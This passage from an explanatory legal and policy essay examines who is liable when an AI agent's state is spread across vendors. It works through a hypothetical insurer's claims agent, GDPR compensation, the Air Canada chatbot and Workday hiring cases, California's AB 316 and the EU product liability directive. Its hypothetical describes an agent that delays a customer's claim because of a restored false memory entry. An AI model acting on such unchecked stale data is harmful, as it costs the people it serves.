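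Current US plans concentrate on getting incidents reported. Hoefer reports that a White House task force put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report incidents. According to PYMNTS, a bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran would give companies seven days to notify the Commerce Department of certain dangerous incidents. After an incident is reported, someone still has to find out why it happened. Outside assessors who already work inside AI companies could do part of this, though NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot program much more restrictive than its chief executive had promised.

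On balance, there is a strong case for a standing investigator for severe incidents that involve several companies. It could set its own scope, order every company on the first day to preserve its records, and read all of those records. It would still need help from the companies' engineers, as the NTSB does. Voluntary reports would remain the main source of information about smaller incidents, because no agency has the staff to investigate each one.

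The false refusals are one of these smaller events. Sixty-one slow claims at a home insurer would hardly justify sending a team, but the second insurer may have 40 more, and other clients of the platform may have some that they attribute to bad luck. An agency that collected short reports from all of them could notice that the cases involve the same platform, which none of the insurers could see alone.

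## Answering to the person harmed

An investigation may find that the decisive mistake happened at a company the injured person has never heard of. Suppose the insurer has corrected its customer's records. The memory vendor's database then fails, and the vendor restores an old backup without reapplying its list of deletions, so the false refusal returns. When another pipe bursts in the customer's kitchen, the agent puts her new claim in the review queue, and damp spreads under the floor while she waits for a plumber. The delay costs her €10,000 in extra damage and hotel bills that her policy doesn't cover.

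She can start with the insurer, because she has a contract with it and doesn't need to know how the agent works to make a claim. National law determines whether the delay breached the contract and which losses she can claim. Data protection law gives her a second claim, which she can also bring against the vendor.

### Compensation under the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR gives a right to compensation to anyone who suffers damage because of an infringement of the regulation. The damage can be financial or non-material, such as distress. In a 2023 case against Austria's postal company (C-300/21), the Court of Justice held that the claimant must show actual damage and a causal link to the infringement, but that the damage need not reach any particular level of seriousness.

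Under the GDPR, a controller is liable for damage from any unlawful processing in which it is involved. A processor is liable only if it breached a GDPR duty specific to processors, or acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. Either can escape liability by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The EU Court of Justice reads this exemption narrowly. In *juris* (C-741/21, 2024), it held that a controller can't escape liability simply by blaming someone who acted under its authority.

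When the customer's first claim went into the queue, the memory vendor had stored exactly what it received, so it would probably owe her nothing. The insurer had relied on inaccurate data and could owe her the full compensation. This time the vendor has also failed, because it restored an entry it had been told to delete. If both companies are responsible for damage from the same processing, each is liable for all of it, so she can collect the €10,000 from either one, but only once. She can sue in the courts of the EU country where she lives.

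Article 82 probably wouldn't make a supplier liable if its fault lay in state that contained no personal data, such as the retrieval vendor's outdated page of the claims manual. The customer would then have to show that the insurer itself had processed her data unlawfully, or rely on her insurance policy.

### Dividing the €10,000

Suppose a court finds the memory vendor 60 percent responsible and the insurer 40 percent, because the insurer's rule still let an unchecked note send a claim to review. The customer sues only the insurer, which pays her in full. Under Article 82(5), it can then claim back the vendor's share:

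0.60 × €10,000 = €6,000

It could also seek that sum from the platform, which is fully liable to the insurer when a sub-processor fails to meet its data protection obligations.

But suppose the insurer's contract with the platform caps claims against the platform and its suppliers at one year's fees, or €2,400. If the cap is enforceable, the insurer recovers €2,400 and bears €7,600, nearly twice its share of the responsibility. A court might refuse to apply the cap, for instance if the vendor was grossly negligent, but that depends on national contract law.

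The customer never agreed to the cap, so it can't reduce what she receives. If she sues the vendor instead, it has to pay her €10,000 and can claim €4,000 from the insurer.

| Whom she sues | Insurer finally bears | Memory vendor finally bears |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer, with no cap | €4,000 | €6,000 |
| Insurer, with an enforceable cap | €7,600 | €2,400 |
| Memory vendor | €4,000 | €6,000 |

The last row assumes the insurer hasn't also promised to reimburse the vendor for customers' claims, which some contracts require. With the cap in place, how the companies finally split the loss depends on which one she sues. She is likely to choose the insurer, because she knows its name and can prove she dealt with it. Before signing, the insurer should therefore ask for a separate, higher cap for data protection claims and check that the supplier has insurance to pay them.

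### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a passenger could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. It also linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew, and then applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

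British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. The member ruled that an airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether it appears on a fixed page or comes from a chatbot. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

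The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Still, its reasoning makes it hard for a deployer to answer a customer's claim by blaming its own software. Moffatt didn't have to find out who had built the chatbot or where it had got the wrong rule. The insurer's customer has a harder case in one respect. Moffatt relied on a false statement that the chatbot had made to him, which the tribunal treated as negligent misrepresentation. The insurer's agent told its customer nothing false but used a false statement that she couldn't see, so she would need a different legal ground.

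### Suing the vendor in Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued the software vendor Workday but not the companies that deployed its software. From 2017, he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software to screen applicants, and all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only sells software, and that US employment discrimination law covers employers.

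Judge Rita Lin let the main claims against Workday proceed in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). The statutes count "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and she held that a vendor can be an agent if employers have handed it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants. At the hearing, she had asked about a vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew about this. Lin reasoned that if the vendor weren't liable either, apparently nobody would be.

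She also explained where a vendor's liability stops. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet, removes everyone over 40, and emails the rejections, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider is the employer's agent, because their products take no part in the decision.

Under this test, a memory vendor that stores and returns text looks like the email company. It would look more like Workday if its software scored customers or decided which past events should count against them. The platform is harder to classify. It could argue that its software only applied the insurer's rule about refusals, and Lin did distinguish Workday's alleged role from applying an employer's criteria by rote. But the platform's software also wrote the summary that triggered the rule. The comparison is limited because the order interprets employment statutes, and no similar law makes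 an insurer's suppliers liable for slow claims.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley hadn't alleged facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate. The remaining claims allege *disparate impact*, in which a practice disadvantages a protected group, whatever its purpose. HR Dive reports that in 2025 the court preliminarily approved a nationwide collective action over age discrimination.

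A May 2026 dispute over evidence is more relevant to agents whose state is spread across companies. The plaintiffs wanted data on people who had applied to Workday's customers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to hand over the data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain it from its customers on demand. Some of the companies the plaintiffs had subpoenaed told them to ask Workday. The judge encouraged the parties to work out a solution. She also ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the results of Workday's own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice.

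The ruling depended heavily on the contract, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). Under Workday's standard agreement, each customer owns its content. The firm advises employers to negotiate for access to their applicant and scoring data and any bias test results, and for the vendor's help in a lawsuit. The insurer needs much the same terms from its platform, since a court might expect the insurer to produce summaries that it can't export.

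On 22 June, Lin allowed claims under California law as well. Workday had argued that it could be liable only if its customers were. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, a second note by Maatman and colleagues, explains that she disagreed because, under a 2023 decision of the state's supreme court, an agent is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity. She also refused to dismiss a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs of illness. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026) gives a gap in employment history as an example.

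The latest ruling listed in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, from early July, denied Workday an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Workday says the allegations are false and that its tools consider only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions. No court has decided whether the tools discriminate. The case establishes that a vendor can be a proper defendant, at least at this stage and in this court, but nobody has won compensation from one.

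### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has barred one version of Air Canada's argument by statute. Under AB 316, which has applied since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*).

The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow but targeted. AB 316 creates no new right to compensation, so a claimant still has to prove negligence or some other existing ground. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that somebody else was at fault. If the insurer were in California, it couldn't tell a court that its agent had queued the claim by itself. It could argue that the water would have ruined the floor anyway, that nobody could have foreseen the return of a deleted entry, or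 that the memory vendor was mostly to blame.

AB 316 prevents a company from blaming a machine, but it doesn't stop six companies from shifting responsibility to one another. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, the state's labor federation supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed it.

### When software counts as a defective product

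Under product liability, a person injured by a defective product has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The EU is replacing its 1985 rules with a directive that expressly includes software. The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

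The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, but not information, as a product, even if customers only reach the software over a network. A *related service*, meaning a digital service the product needs to perform one of its functions, counts as a component. The product's manufacturer is liable for such a component if the manufacturer supplied it or agreed to its integration. If a defective component causes damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the product's manufacturer or the component's manufacturer.

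The memory store fits this description fairly well. The agent can't recall earlier claims without it, and the platform chose the vendor and connected its service. If a defect in the vendor's software makes deleted entries reappear, both the vendor and the platform could be liable. If the software returns a false sentence exactly as it was stored, the sentence is information, and the store is probably not defective. The customer would then have to argue that the platform's agent was defective, because its software wrote the sentence and acted on it.

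The booking firm's tool server is less likely to count as part of the platform's product. The agent can't book plumbers without it, but the insurer arranged the connection. A manufacturer doesn't consent to a component by making a connection technically possible or by recommending certain brands, so supporting MCP is not enough to make the platform liable for every server that a client connects. That would change if the platform presented the booking server as part of its own product. The server's software is itself a product, so the customer could also claim against its manufacturer if the software was defective. The plumber's visit is a service, which the directive doesn't cover.

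The directive also treats an insurer as a manufacturer if the insurer presents itself as the maker by putting its own name on the agent.

The limits on damage and defectiveness are bigger obstacles for the customer. The directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of private data. Pure economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves, so a claim like Mobley's would fail. The customer's ruined floor qualifies, as do the financial losses that follow from it, such as the hotel bill. If the agent had wrongly refused to pay a €10,000 repair bill, her loss would have been purely economic.

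A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A court could decide that people expect claims software to be accurate but don't rely on it to keep their floors dry. The customer's best reply is that this agent books emergency repairs, and that the directive takes account of whether a product meant to prevent damage fails to do so. Her argument would be much easier if the same memory store served an agent that controlled her boiler, and a false entry made it switch off the heating during a frost.

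Her agent may also be too old for the new rules to cover. It was already in use two years ago, so the 1985 rules apply unless somebody has substantially modified it since the new ones took effect. A software update or an AI system's continuous learning can count as a substantial modification, but it is unclear whether adding entries to a memory store counts as learning. The directive's default definition also requires a modification to change the product's purpose or create a new risk, which most entries wouldn't do.

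### Getting evidence and proving the defect

Under the new rules, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The order can include documents the company has to compile for the case, and the court can ask for them in a form that a non-specialist can follow. If the company doesn't comply, or if the product lacks logging functions that the law requires, the court presumes that the product was defective.

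If the case is so technical that full proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the customer has to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the damage. She doesn't have to explain the inner workings of the AI system, or how they make her case harder to prove. The defendant can contest all of this, including whether the difficulty is excessive.

These rules address the problem of expired logs quite well if the company that kept the logs is a defendant. But the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so if she sues only the platform and the memory vendor holds the decisive log, the directive gives her no right to see it. She could sue both, since the vendor may be liable as a component maker, but she would have to know about the vendor before its log expired.

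A manufacturer can't use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person. But the directive does allow a manufacturer that integrates a small company's software to agree not to seek reimbursement from that company. If the memory vendor were small enough, such an agreement might leave the platform to bear the whole loss, much as the cap leaves the insurer to bear most of it.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. A claimant whose loss is purely economic and involves no breach of data protection law therefore depends mostly on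 national contract and fault rules.

### Whether the deployer should answer for everything

The simplest rule would make the deployer liable to the injured person for every failure in its agent's state, much as the Cloud Security Alliance assigns accountability to its Agent Owner. The customer could claim against one company, the insurer named on her policy, without tracing a backup through three companies. The insurer decided to use the agent and profits from it. It can spread losses over many policyholders, choose between platforms, and switch off long-term memory if no vendor offers acceptable terms. Having to pay for its suppliers' mistakes would also give it good reason to ask, before signing a contract, how they restore backups.

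The objection is that the insurer would pay for harm caused by data stores it can't see. It had no way to watch the memory vendor restore the backup. A large claim might also bankrupt a small insurer, and the injured person could win in court and collect nothing.

Making only the deployer liable would also weaken the vendor's reason to prevent harm. Suppose the same backup error affects one customer at each of 500 insurers, with the same figures as before. The vendor's share of the damage is €3 million, but the caps limit what it pays to at most €1.2 million. A €2 million repair, which none of the insurers could make, would cost less than the damage it prevents. But unless the vendor feared losing clients, it would save money by leaving the error in place.

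Article 82 is better for the customer because the insurer has to pay her in full without becoming the only company that can be liable. Its weakness is that a contractual liability cap can shift the vendor's share back to the insurer. A legislator could fix this by making caps unenforceable against a deployer that has already paid an injured person, at least if the supplier controlled the faulty store and the deployer could not inspect it. Vendors would probably charge more, and small vendors might have trouble buying insurance. But the price of the memory service would then include the cost of its mistakes, and an insurer comparing two platforms could see the difference before signing.
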